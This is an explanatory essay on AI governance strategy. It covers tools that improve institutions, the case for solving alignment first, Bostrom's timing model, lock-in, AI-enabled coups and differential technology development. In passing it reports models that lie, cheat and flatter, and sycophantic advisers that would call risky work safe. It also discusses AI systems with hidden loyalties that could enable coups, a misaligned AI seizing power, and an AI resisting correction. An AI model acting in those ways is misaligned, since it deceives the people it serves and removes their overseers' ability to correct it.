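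Douglas expects much of the progress to be self-reinforcing, as when a well-informed legislature pays for better statistics, which then inform the legislature. If each improvement leads to 0.8 further improvements on average, ten initial ones eventually become 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 in total, and progress stops. If each leads to 1.1, the improvements keep multiplying. Useful tools would be worth building in either case, but only in the second would they push society past a tipping point. Nobody has measured how many further improvements each one leads to in a real government.

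The necessary level of coordination might also be intolerable. One commenter imagined people living almost like drones in an insect colony. Douglas thinks this is possible but unlikely, because society would probably have to rule out only a limited number of dangerous activities. He still expects some concentration of power, and notes that the easy way to make a civilisation coherent is to put a dictator in charge. Governments would need to become much better at preventing misuse of technology, and citizens much better at overseeing governments.

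### Factions, cliques and premature promises

Better coordination within groups can make conflict between them worse. Another commenter asked why Douglas's plan would not produce a few harmonious echo chambers that were hostile to one another and wrong about something crucial. The question is worth taking seriously because in 1914 railways and military staffs enabled Europe's great powers to mobilise millions of soldiers on a timetable, which made the crisis harder to stop. A tool that helps a government plan may not help it reach an agreement with its rivals.

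Within a country, the danger comes from small groups. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power at everyone else's expense and keep it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) points out that small groups with clear interests already find it easier to organise. Ten companies can agree to fix a price more easily than their ten million customers can organise to resist it. Cheap, widely available tools might therefore help the customers most, while tools that are expensive to run, or that keep their users' dealings secret, would be more useful to the companies. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and plotting a coup among the possible abuses.

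Tools that improve judgement may be safer. Leong argues in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* that reckless people are less likely to want technology that makes them wiser, and less likely to know what to do with it. This is plausible for an assistant that helps users question their assumptions, but much less so for a system that finds allies and monitors secret agreements, since someone plotting a coup would know how to use it.

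Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry about tools that bind people to their commitments. A group that can make its threats credible can extort its opponents, so rivals may race to get that power. Humanity might also bind itself to a choice before it is wise enough to make a good one. Watney's example of writing about alignment in training data shows how quickly expert advice can change. If countries had put the earlier advice into a treaty and given AI systems the power to enforce it, they might now need every signatory's consent to stop doing harm.

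Forethought nevertheless expects speeding up some versions of these tools to do more good than harm. It thinks people will almost inevitably build them at some point, so those who care about the dangers should get involved early. It also thinks AI companies and countries may be unable to choose caution without better ways of coordinating. The argument from inevitability supports work on safer designs more than it supports speed, since speeding up a tool that someone will soon build anyway gains less time. Forethought says it is not yet confident which coordination tools are best to pursue.

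### The precedent of the internet

People once had similar hopes for the internet. A commenter on Douglas's essay wrote that, in 1980, the internet would have sounded like a much bigger boost to coordination and sensible decisions than language models did in 2025. In practice, the internet helped in some ways and hurt in others. The commenter expected people who build AI tools for reasoning to have about as much effect as internet activists had.

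Another commenter, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative, with people who cared about their reputations and many decentralised systems that worked well. The commenter thought the trouble began some time after Facebook's launch, when the company measured what kept users engaged and found that it was rage. If so, the damage came from what companies optimised for rather than from connecting people. This is only slightly reassuring, because AI companies also compete for users, and the commenter already saw models that lied, cheated and flattered.

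Douglas also expected language models to make things both better and worse by default. But he thought AI might turn out better than the internet because coordination problems are now obvious, and because the people who run leading AI companies are somewhat worried about causing extinction. A few companies control the technology, which may make it easier to steer. Much also depends on helping a few powerful decision-makers, which is easier than improving everyone's judgement.

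The point about decision-makers is the most persuasive of these. A few hundred officials could use carefully tested tools even if the chatbots everyone else used were flattering and unreliable. The worries of company leaders are weaker evidence, because competition can keep even a worried leader from slowing down. Concentrated control can also help whoever has it steer AI in their own interests.

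The internet has produced at least one encouraging tool. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users add context to misleading posts and displays a note when people who usually disagree rate it helpful. One commenter called it probably the most successful recent tool of its kind, and pointed out that it relies on a fairly simple algorithm rather than a language model. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a possible tool that would add similar notes to potentially misleading material anywhere on the internet.

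AI could also worsen the information people rely on. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes threats to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI for epistemics* (2026) that feedback loops could make people's understanding much better or much worse than in the past. They see this as a reason to start work early. It is also a reason to test the tools carefully, since a popular tool that misled people could weaken the judgement they need to notice its faults.

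### Steering an institution and aligning an AI

Douglas recognises that his plan may replace one alignment problem with another. AI researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them. Researchers also want ways to oversee systems that do more work than any person can check, and they worry that a system will develop goals of its own during training. Institutions have similar problems. A ministry may resist reform, its auditors can read only a fraction of its files, and one of its departments may put its own budget ahead of the ministry's purpose.

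A commenter argued that institutions behave much better than an AI with the same powers would, using the US Federal Reserve as an example. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and it mostly does so within legal and ethical limits. If someone built an AI that could replace the Federal Reserve and was equally willing to accept correction, people would say the builder had solved alignment.

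This makes improving institutions look easier than aligning AI, but the same commenter thought it might still be harder. Researchers cannot look inside officials' brains as they can look inside a model, and they cannot copy a central bank to see how it behaves in a thousand test crises. They also have no equivalent of training, which improves a model through many small adjustments to its numbers. Powerful institutions already exist, so reformers cannot start from scratch.

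Douglas replied that replacing the institution with a well-aligned AI would not entirely avoid the problem, because someone would still have to decide whose wishes the AI should follow. If it followed an institution, that institution would need to be trustworthy, and if it followed humanity as a whole, its designers would need a way to combine what billions of people want. So institutional work is still necessary, although technical alignment might make some of it much easier.

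### Whether the tools can arrive in time

The tools-first view depends on AI making institutions more competent before it creates problems they cannot handle. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes several possible sequences of events. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly, so extremely powerful AI arrives while institutions are much as they are now. AI might instead transform the economy first, which could leave society richer and more experienced with AI, or divided by mass unemployment. On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, and governments can use these abilities when more dangerous systems arrive.

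Preparing to automate safety research seems especially important on the silent path. On the epistemics-first path, coordination will become easier, so it makes more sense to prepare plans that need a lot of it. Forethought thinks planning only for a sudden explosion is risky. Existing AI seems close to being able to transform how people reason, and technologies rarely advance in one large jump.

Douglas accepts that his strategy fails if progress is too fast. In 2025, he thought that society could get much more out of the models it already had, and that Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest, might be good enough for any tool that everyone would need to use. Tools for diplomacy or for overseeing AI companies might need more advanced models, but only a small number of people would have to adopt those tools.

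Since then, models have improved enough to make many of the tools easier to build, but there may be less time to use them. METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic fits the silent path better than the epistemics-first one, as do reports of powerful unreleased models. A regulator that can use only public models will have weaker tools than the companies it oversees.

### From sketches to working tools

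Forethought's series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) makes the tools-first view more concrete by describing tools for checking claims, making personal decisions, forecasting, coordinating and verifying promises. One of the simplest would help a group of 3 to 300 people make a decision. An AI system would interview each person privately, map where they agree and disagree, and propose a statement or next step. People could approve the proposal or complain about it, and the system would revise it until enough of them could accept it.

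A more difficult design gives each side in a negotiation its own AI delegate, with a neutral AI mediator between them. The mediator hears both sides' secrets and looks for a deal that both would like. But economists have proved that no such system can always make honesty each side's best strategy without missing many good deals. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £100, a seller would accept £60, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the figures they report. If both are honest, the price is £80 and the buyer gains £20. If the buyer claims £70 is the limit, the price falls to £65 and the buyer's gain rises to £35. The same lie would prevent a deal if the seller needed £75, although both would have gained from trading. Forethought therefore hopes only to make lying rarely worthwhile.

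The design most relevant to institutions is a tool for democratic oversight. In the UK's Horizon scandal, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because it relied on a faulty computer system. Forethought imagines an AI system that would compare an institution's public claims with its internal records inside a secure environment and alert human investigators to serious discrepancies without releasing the records. An existing oversight body could use a basic version on data it already has the right to see. Continuous access to more data might require new laws, which the institutions under scrutiny may resist. Officials might also tamper with the records the AI reads.

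The tools that would help most with an agreement to slow AI are among the hardest to build. Forethought lists its six coordination tools roughly from most to least achievable, and puts confidential monitoring last. The monitor would have to be extremely reliable and able to detect convincing fake records supplied by a company. Businesses have clear reasons to pay for faster meetings and cheaper arbitration, but less reason to pay for a system that mostly benefits the public. Forethought therefore sees a larger role for governments and philanthropists.

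The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit, has begun funding people to build such tools. Its twelve-week programme in 2025, the *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, offered participants $25,000 to $50,000 each to work on pilot projects. According to a reply in Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, but some applications may be held back because people do not trust the underlying models to be unbiased.

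Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) predicts that, as AI automates research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly. Work on scaffolding would then matter less, and people's ability to tell trustworthy tools from merely persuasive ones would matter more.

*Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* suggests that the tools could themselves lead to a pause. AI advisers with good judgement might recognise that uncontrolled self-improvement was too dangerous and help people stop it. But the leaders they advised might not want to hear this. One commenter on Douglas's essay thought the biggest barrier to using models as decision-making assistants was probably sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them. A sycophantic adviser might assure an ambitious chief executive that it was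 safe to continue.

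## The case for solving AI alignment first

AI tools can improve institutions only to the extent that they are well aligned, and a chatbot that flatters its user is not. Supporters of the alignment-first view think every plan for governing AI depends on alignment in a similar way. If powerful AI does what people intend, they argue, it will transform every institution and soon make most of today's repairs obsolete. Otherwise, it may push people aside, and the quality of their institutions will no longer matter.

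### Why present institutions might become obsolete

A clear statement of this argument comes from a comment under Stephen Casper's post *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), which takes the opposite view. Casper argues that alignment is enough for safety only if the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible, and AI's combined effects on society don't cause a catastrophe. He points out that engineers have almost solved the "alignment" of nuclear technology, since reactors make electricity and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. He wants AI safety workers to prioritize government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness.

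The commenter replied that powerful AI would completely change the problem. If people can control or align it, they will no longer face today's coordination problems, most of which greater intelligence could solve. The commenter expected a critical period of a few decades at most, during which humanity hands over to some kind of successor, such as aligned AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence. For example, a reformer who spends five years speeding up a planning office will have wasted the effort if, by the third year, AI can do the office's work in an afternoon.

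In a related argument from 2002, Nick Bostrom suggested that it could be good to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, early rather than late. It would help with other risks, he reasoned, and humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

Casper answered that people who think this way expect human institutions to lose control to some small regime, which he considers unlikely. He added that people can easily use this reasoning to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied expecting a takeover, but argued that smarter systems would force almost all government institutions to change how they operate, as the internet and the spread of democracy already had. In the commenter's view, the present institutions need not survive as long as future ones make good decisions.

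Casper and his critics also disagree about how much technical work remains. Casper thought it more likely than not that alignment methods were already good enough. Another commenter expected future AI to be much harder to align, and said that avoiding extinction would require both adequate safety practices and people who follow them. Similarly, high-security laboratories were worth inventing even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses with too little protection.

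Suppose developers have a 30% chance of aligning AI, people have an 80% chance of using aligned AI well, and a good outcome requires both. The overall chance is then 24%. Raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points would add 8 points to the overall chance, while raising the chance of good use by ten would add only 3. If the two chances were reversed, improving use would help more. Casper's confidence in existing methods puts him closer to the second case, but the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI struggle to control their unreleased models have made that confidence harder to share. The claim that institutions will become obsolete goes further than either case, because it implies that once AI is aligned, people will almost certainly use it well, however bad their institutions are today.

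### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* how long people should wait for AI to become safer. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

In its simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. The model assumes superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

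Waiting lets researchers reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk at launch is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's delay makes the launch about 2 percentage points safer. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so about 2% of people die because of the delay, which roughly offsets the gain in safety. In general, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. When the risk falls by a tenth a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19%. Bostrom's waiting times follow from this formula.

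| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In a more detailed model, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system and use it in the research. In one version, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and still leaves a risk of about 26%. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then perhaps pause before deploying it fully. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

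This is a difficulty for the institutions-first view, which would usually slow AI down before it reaches that point. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. A pause could also push AI development into the military or into less cooperative countries. But institutions matter even in his technical model, since he notes that safety tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results affect deployment.

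### What the calculation leaves out

The optimal wait is much longer when future generations count. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* repeated the calculation for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. In the case where the optimal wait in Bostrom's model is 8 months, they would wait 11 years. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

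Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs the danger from AI against other dangers it could remove, as in Bostrom's 2002 remark. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Humanity would then have the best chance of surviving if people waited nearly thirty years, until the AI risk was about 1%. Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles. A developer who would not launch at a 50% risk might do so at 20%, so spreading safety techniques might not always make humanity safer.

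Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. One commenter asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got it. In a world of 8 billion people, that would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. The case for launching early therefore depends on who controls the treatment and whether they share it, which are questions about institutions.

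Bostrom replied to critics that he was examining one moral perspective and did not endorse it as the whole truth. The mathematician Olle Häggström was not reassured. His *Full speed ahead* treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Becoming wiser without superintelligence

Some commenters objected that building superintelligence and staying as foolish as we are now are not the only options. One argued that less autonomous and less general AI could already bring major benefits, including better judgement, and that each gain in wisdom would make reckless gambles less likely. Others suggested enhancing human intelligence or investing directly in medicine that slows ageing.

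Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. If death rates fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the 1.3-year pause in his detailed model would lengthen to 6.3 years. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, even a view that counts only existing people would favour much slower AI development.

The disagreement is then about how much wiser people can become with weaker technology. The commenter who proposed using limited AI conceded that superintelligence might be the only thing that could stop destructive technology from spreading. Another commenter thought a pause was difficult but feasible, and that putting competent people in charge in many of the places that matter was much less realistic. This pessimism about institutions is a better argument for pausing to do alignment research than for pausing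 to reform institutions.

### Whose intentions the AI would follow

As Douglas pointed out, someone would still have to decide whose wishes a well-aligned AI should follow. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that whoever builds superintelligence must give it a chain of command or a constitution. The simplest choice is to let the project's governing board settle anything the constitution leaves unclear and decide when to change it. If the AI soon does nearly all the work in the economy, the board may become something like a world government, and it would be up to the board whether to hand power back to everyone else.

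Alignment would therefore move the institutional problem to one company's board and any court or legislature that could overrule it. The problem might be smaller there, because reforming those bodies is easier than reforming a whole society.

Developers could try to avoid the problem by building an AI that wants to do good rather than one that simply obeys. MacAskill sees some value in this because such an AI might push back against a leader's selfish requests, as a good adviser would. But someone would still have to choose its values, and if they chose wrongly, an AI confident in those values might resist correction. He also expects companies to prefer models that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy.

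The commenter's claim that smarter people could solve most coordination problems also has a weakness. MacAskill points out that researchers have known for decades about voting methods much better than having each voter pick one candidate and electing whoever gets the most votes. Hardly any major institution has adopted them, because a new method changes who holds power. A superintelligent AI might find an even better method, but the politicians who benefit from the old one would still have a reason to ignore the AI's advice.

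Casper considers two futures in which humanity survives highly transformative AI, one where a small coalition monopolises the technology and one where it spreads. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, since no country dominated the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. If aligned AI spreads, some of the people it obeys will be malicious or reckless, and societies will need institutions to restrain them. If a coalition keeps control, everyone else will depend on its rules.

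### How advanced AI could make bad institutions permanent

Lock-in happens when an arrangement becomes very hard to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines it more precisely as a shift from notable uncertainty about some important feature of the long-term future to a state where far fewer outcomes have any real chance. Examples include human extinction and a world in which every powerful group has permanently adopted a narrow range of values.

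Institutions have rarely kept the same aims for long because they depend on people, who die, disagree and change their minds. General Franco chose Juan Carlos to continue his regime in Spain, but after Franco died in 1975, the new king helped bring in democracy. AGI could make such reversals much rarer. An institution could store its founding values in an AI system, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to prevent accidental changes. If the AI doing its daily work began to drift from those values, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original. It could also put hard decisions to many copies with different experiences and follow the majority.

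Outsiders might overthrow an institution served by loyal AI systems, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it could pursue its original aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. The AI systems could watch for anyone trying to build a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction. The paper argues that this would be feasible and doesn't claim that people would choose to do it. Some stability could be valuable, for instance in preserving liberal democracy.

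An institution can lock in its values this way only if it has aligned AI. Solving alignment would therefore make bad institutions more dangerous as well as giving good ones more power. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bad government has a 3% chance of being replaced each year. It will last about 33 years on average. If loyal AI reduces that chance to 0.01%, it will last about 10,000 years on average. People who plan to align AI first and fix institutions afterwards need to be confident that the institutions will still be fixable.

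### Coups that need few people

A small group might also seize power before any such institution exists. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Even dictators today need soldiers and civil servants to govern, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, and those people can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI that surpassed the best human experts in strategy, cyberattacks and weapons development could make such refusals irrelevant.

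Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three sources of risk. Leaders could replace the people who work for them with AI loyal only to them. Someone could give an AI secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that an army's own system would obey someone else at the decisive moment. And a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, perhaps because their company had not released them.

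Alignment to the user would make the first of these coups easier. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* observed that if someone told an AI to take over a country and it handed that person power, alignment would seem to be working. The same participant thought an attempted coup could also help a misaligned AI seize power for itself, since the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. Better alignment would reduce the risk of an AI seizing power for itself, but not the risk of it handing power to a user who asks for it.

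The remedies combine technical work with institutional rules. The proposals MacAskill summarizes include training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, testing it for hidden loyalties, and limiting access to it, even for senior executives. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government could oversee it. Engineers can train a model to refuse, but if their chief executive can order them to remove that training, the safeguard depends on whether anyone can block the order.

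### Keeping options open

Like Watney, MacAskill wants society to be able to choose later, when it knows more. For example, he would like governments to postpone large-scale claims to resources in space, because whoever took them first could gain a lasting advantage. He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire after perhaps 20 years unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation would be ruled by earlier ones. MacAskill suggests that if AI made change much faster, a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work.

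MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks the same approach could suit a national or multinational project to build AGI, as well as decisions about what rights AI systems should have.

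An expiry date works only if someone can refuse to renew. The United States needed partners for Intelsat because an international call has to reach a ground station at the other end. A country with superintelligence might need no partners and could ignore the date. MacAskill suggests that democratic allies of the United States protect their bargaining power by building data centres and expanding their role in making advanced chips. Chip production already depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. The allies' bargaining power would be greatest early on, before the leading country could replace its suppliers, so the first renewal date would have to come well before 20 years had passed.

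## Differential technology development and the choice of order

Each of the three views recommends doing some things before others. Nobody can act on these recommendations if competition alone decides the order. Differential technology development is the attempt to influence that order by speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that raise it, so that protection arrives first.

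### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom proposed differential technology development in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, which argued that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, since a little illegal production does little harm, but not for a microscopic robot that copies itself in the wild, because one breach could be fatal. But people can affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

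In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He described a "period of vulnerability" between the development of dangerous self-copying robots and the deployment of adequate defences. The protection gap extends this idea to any dangerous capability.

Bostrom has also suggested that, unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important capability that is technologically possible. This "technology completion conjecture" leaves open when each capability will arrive, so the choice of order can still matter. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted in *Differential technological development*, Bostrom argues that it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funders can influence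 all of these. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which could have come before long sea voyages and prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

Later writers widened the idea beyond technology. According to a summary by the research group Convergence Analysis, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a good outcome from AI also depends on solving certain philosophical problems before anyone builds it. They recommended "differential intellectual progress", in which work on AI safety, including the philosophy, outpaces work on AI capabilities. Tomasik's ranking of social science above technology fits this wider version. Convergence Analysis proposes the broader term "differential progress" to also cover changes that need no new ideas, such as the spread of democracy to a country where people already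 know how it works.

### Protective technologies and the conditions for using them

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea for governments and research funders. It distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies, and Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each in his chapter.

A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being used without a code. A defensive technology reduces the harm but leaves the dangerous technology as it is. Sandberg's example is car safety equipment such as seat belts, which make a crash less deadly without changing how a car drives. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, such as solar power replacing coal. In AI, alignment techniques would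 be safety technologies, and a vaccine against an AI-designed virus would be a defensive technology. A system that can only design drugs might be a substitute for a more general system that can also plan attacks.

Sandbrink and colleagues say that differential technology development is useful only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change how soon it arrives.

Foresight is easiest when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so scientists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be more destructive than existing weapons. Other dangers are much harder to foresee. In the 1960s, the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it, and American engineers later used it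 to develop a stealth bomber.

Solar power is the best example of people changing a technology's timing. The price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it to about 11% of the original price. People who supported solar power before it could compete on price therefore made it cheap sooner. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also sped up technologies, probably by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them poor models because a superpower spent a noticeable share of its budget on each to win an arms race.

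The two conditions are in tension. Early on, people can still change a technology's course but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, many people and companies depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that this tension is worse for some risks than for others, and that societies have tended to manage a new technology better when they understand how it causes harm. People understand how a virus spreads much better than they understand why an AI system misbehaves. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the retitled, peer-reviewed version of the 2022 paper, concludes that both conditions are "sometimes viable".

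### Bans and speed limits

Sandberg reviews past attempts to hold technologies back and finds mixed results, with no ban completely effective. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could easily copy the code and send it abroad. Governments had more success with laser weapons designed to blind people, which a United Nations protocol prohibited in 1995, before any army had used them on the battlefield. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce the rule.

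AI only partly meets these conditions. Data centres are large and visible, but demand for AI is very high, and several governments and many companies would have to comply.

A ban that some people evade can still change the order in which technologies are developed. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are useful even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. A monopoly can also help delay a technology. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print advanced computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival could take well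 over a decade to catch up.

A speed limit is a compromise between a ban and free development. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) mathematically models a company that is scaling up a technology without knowing whether it will be good or bad for society. The company can learn by scaling up, which it cannot undo, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. It is more willing to gamble than society, because it gains more if the technology turns out well or suffers less if it turns out badly.

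Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping the technology's scale and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The company may stay below the cap. If it does, society benefits too, because the company may know something the regulator does not and is otherwise the less cautious of the two. Under their assumptions, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

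In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to build institutions or find technical fixes, and harms become harder to fix as the technology grows. Both effects give supporters of the institutions-first view a reason to slow down. But the model's regulator can measure the technology's scale and impose a penalty that no company would risk. A speed limit for AI, like a pause, therefore needs competent institutions from the start.

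### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, calling it defensive acceleration ("def/acc" or "d/acc"). *Beyond Defensive Technology* explains that Bostrom emphasised both speeding up defence and slowing offence, while Buterin puts more weight on speeding up defence. Entrepreneur First, a British start-up investor, uses the name for one of its programmes.

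Funding defensive technology has a political advantage, because researchers welcome new funding and resist cuts. It also has a mathematical advantage, which Sandberg draws from work on groups whose members can each act alone. If ten funders each independently have a 20% chance of recognising a good defensive project, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Relying on restraint is risky for the same reason. If ten laboratories each independently have a 20% chance of mistaking a dangerous technology for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them builds it is also about 89%.

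Cybersecurity is a natural place to try the approach because an AI system that finds software weaknesses can help either attackers or defenders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends developing AI tools that favour defenders and fixing weaknesses faster, including in critical infrastructure. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes "differential access", in which AI developers give cyber defenders an advantage by controlling who can use a capability. Its options range from promoting access to denying it by default.

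Under differential access, a company with a powerful new model can let hospitals and electricity suppliers use it to repair their systems before it goes on sale to the public. This does not require anyone to predict or change the order of inventions. But someone has to decide which organizations count as defenders and get early access, and those defenders need staff who can make the repairs before attackers obtain a similar model.

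### Whether a better institution counts as protection

Bostrom listed peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper as beneficial developments "outside technology". In the announcement of their 2022 paper, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and his co-authors saw merit in a broader definition of technology that includes principles for designing institutions.

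The broader definition fits an institution's design better than it fits a working institution. The two-stage lottery for choosing a citizens' assembly resembles a technology because anyone can copy it. A regulator that companies obey is much harder to copy because it also depends on its legal powers, staff and reputation. A funder might speed up a better design for an inspection agency by a year but still have little influence over when a legislature creates the agency.

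An institution can nevertheless do the same job as a protective technology, and sometimes the technology is useless without an institution willing to use it. According to Sandberg, the US military resented permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons. It took years to install them properly and may even have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros.

Institutions can also protect against dangers that nobody has foreseen. A vaccine works against particular diseases, while a good public health agency can investigate any outbreak, including one caused by a new virus. This makes competent institutions especially valuable when the first of Sandbrink's conditions fails. The second condition is hard to meet because governments cannot schedule when institutions will gain trust or experience.

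### Calculating the protection gap

An illustrative calculation shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives *g* months before protection against it. Suppose also that the monthly hazard *h*, the rate at which disaster occurs if it has not already, is constant during that gap. The chance of disaster before protection arrives is then 1 − e^(−hg). With a hazard of 2% per month and a gap of 12 months, this is 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21%.

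Work that brings protection forward by six months cuts the gap to six months and the chance of disaster to about 11%. If the same work also helps developers build the dangerous capability two months earlier, the gap is 12 − 6 + 2 = 8 months and the chance of disaster is about 15%. The work is still worth doing, but the side effect cancels a large part of the benefit.

Work that brings protection forward by *p* months and the danger forward by *d* months shortens the gap between them only when *p* is greater than *d*. An excellent protective tool can therefore make the world less safe if building it speeds up the danger more than it speeds up the protection.

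This condition assumes that the hazard stays the same, but people may be less prepared for a danger that arrives earlier. If the hazard changes to *h′*, the work reduces the risk only when h′(g − p + d) < hg. In the example with an eight-month gap, *h′* must stay below 3% a month. At 4%, the chance of disaster would be about 27%, higher than if nobody had done the work.

Institutions can change both the length of the gap and the hazard during it. A faster regulator approves protection sooner, and a good emergency service lowers the hazard while people wait. Halving the hazard to 1% a month over a 12-month gap reduces the chance of disaster to 11%, and so does halving the gap instead. Delaying the dangerous capability by six months also halves the gap, if work on the protection continues at its usual pace.

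The world will face many such gaps, and they may overlap. If a new dangerous capability arrives every four months and protection against each takes a year, three gaps will usually be open at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) cautions that slow responses alone do not prove that safeguards are inadequate. Existing restrictions may already cover a new capability, or a developer may hold it back until better controls are ready. Protection also does not necessarily fall further behind, because that also depends on how large each change is and how much each improvement in safeguards achieves.

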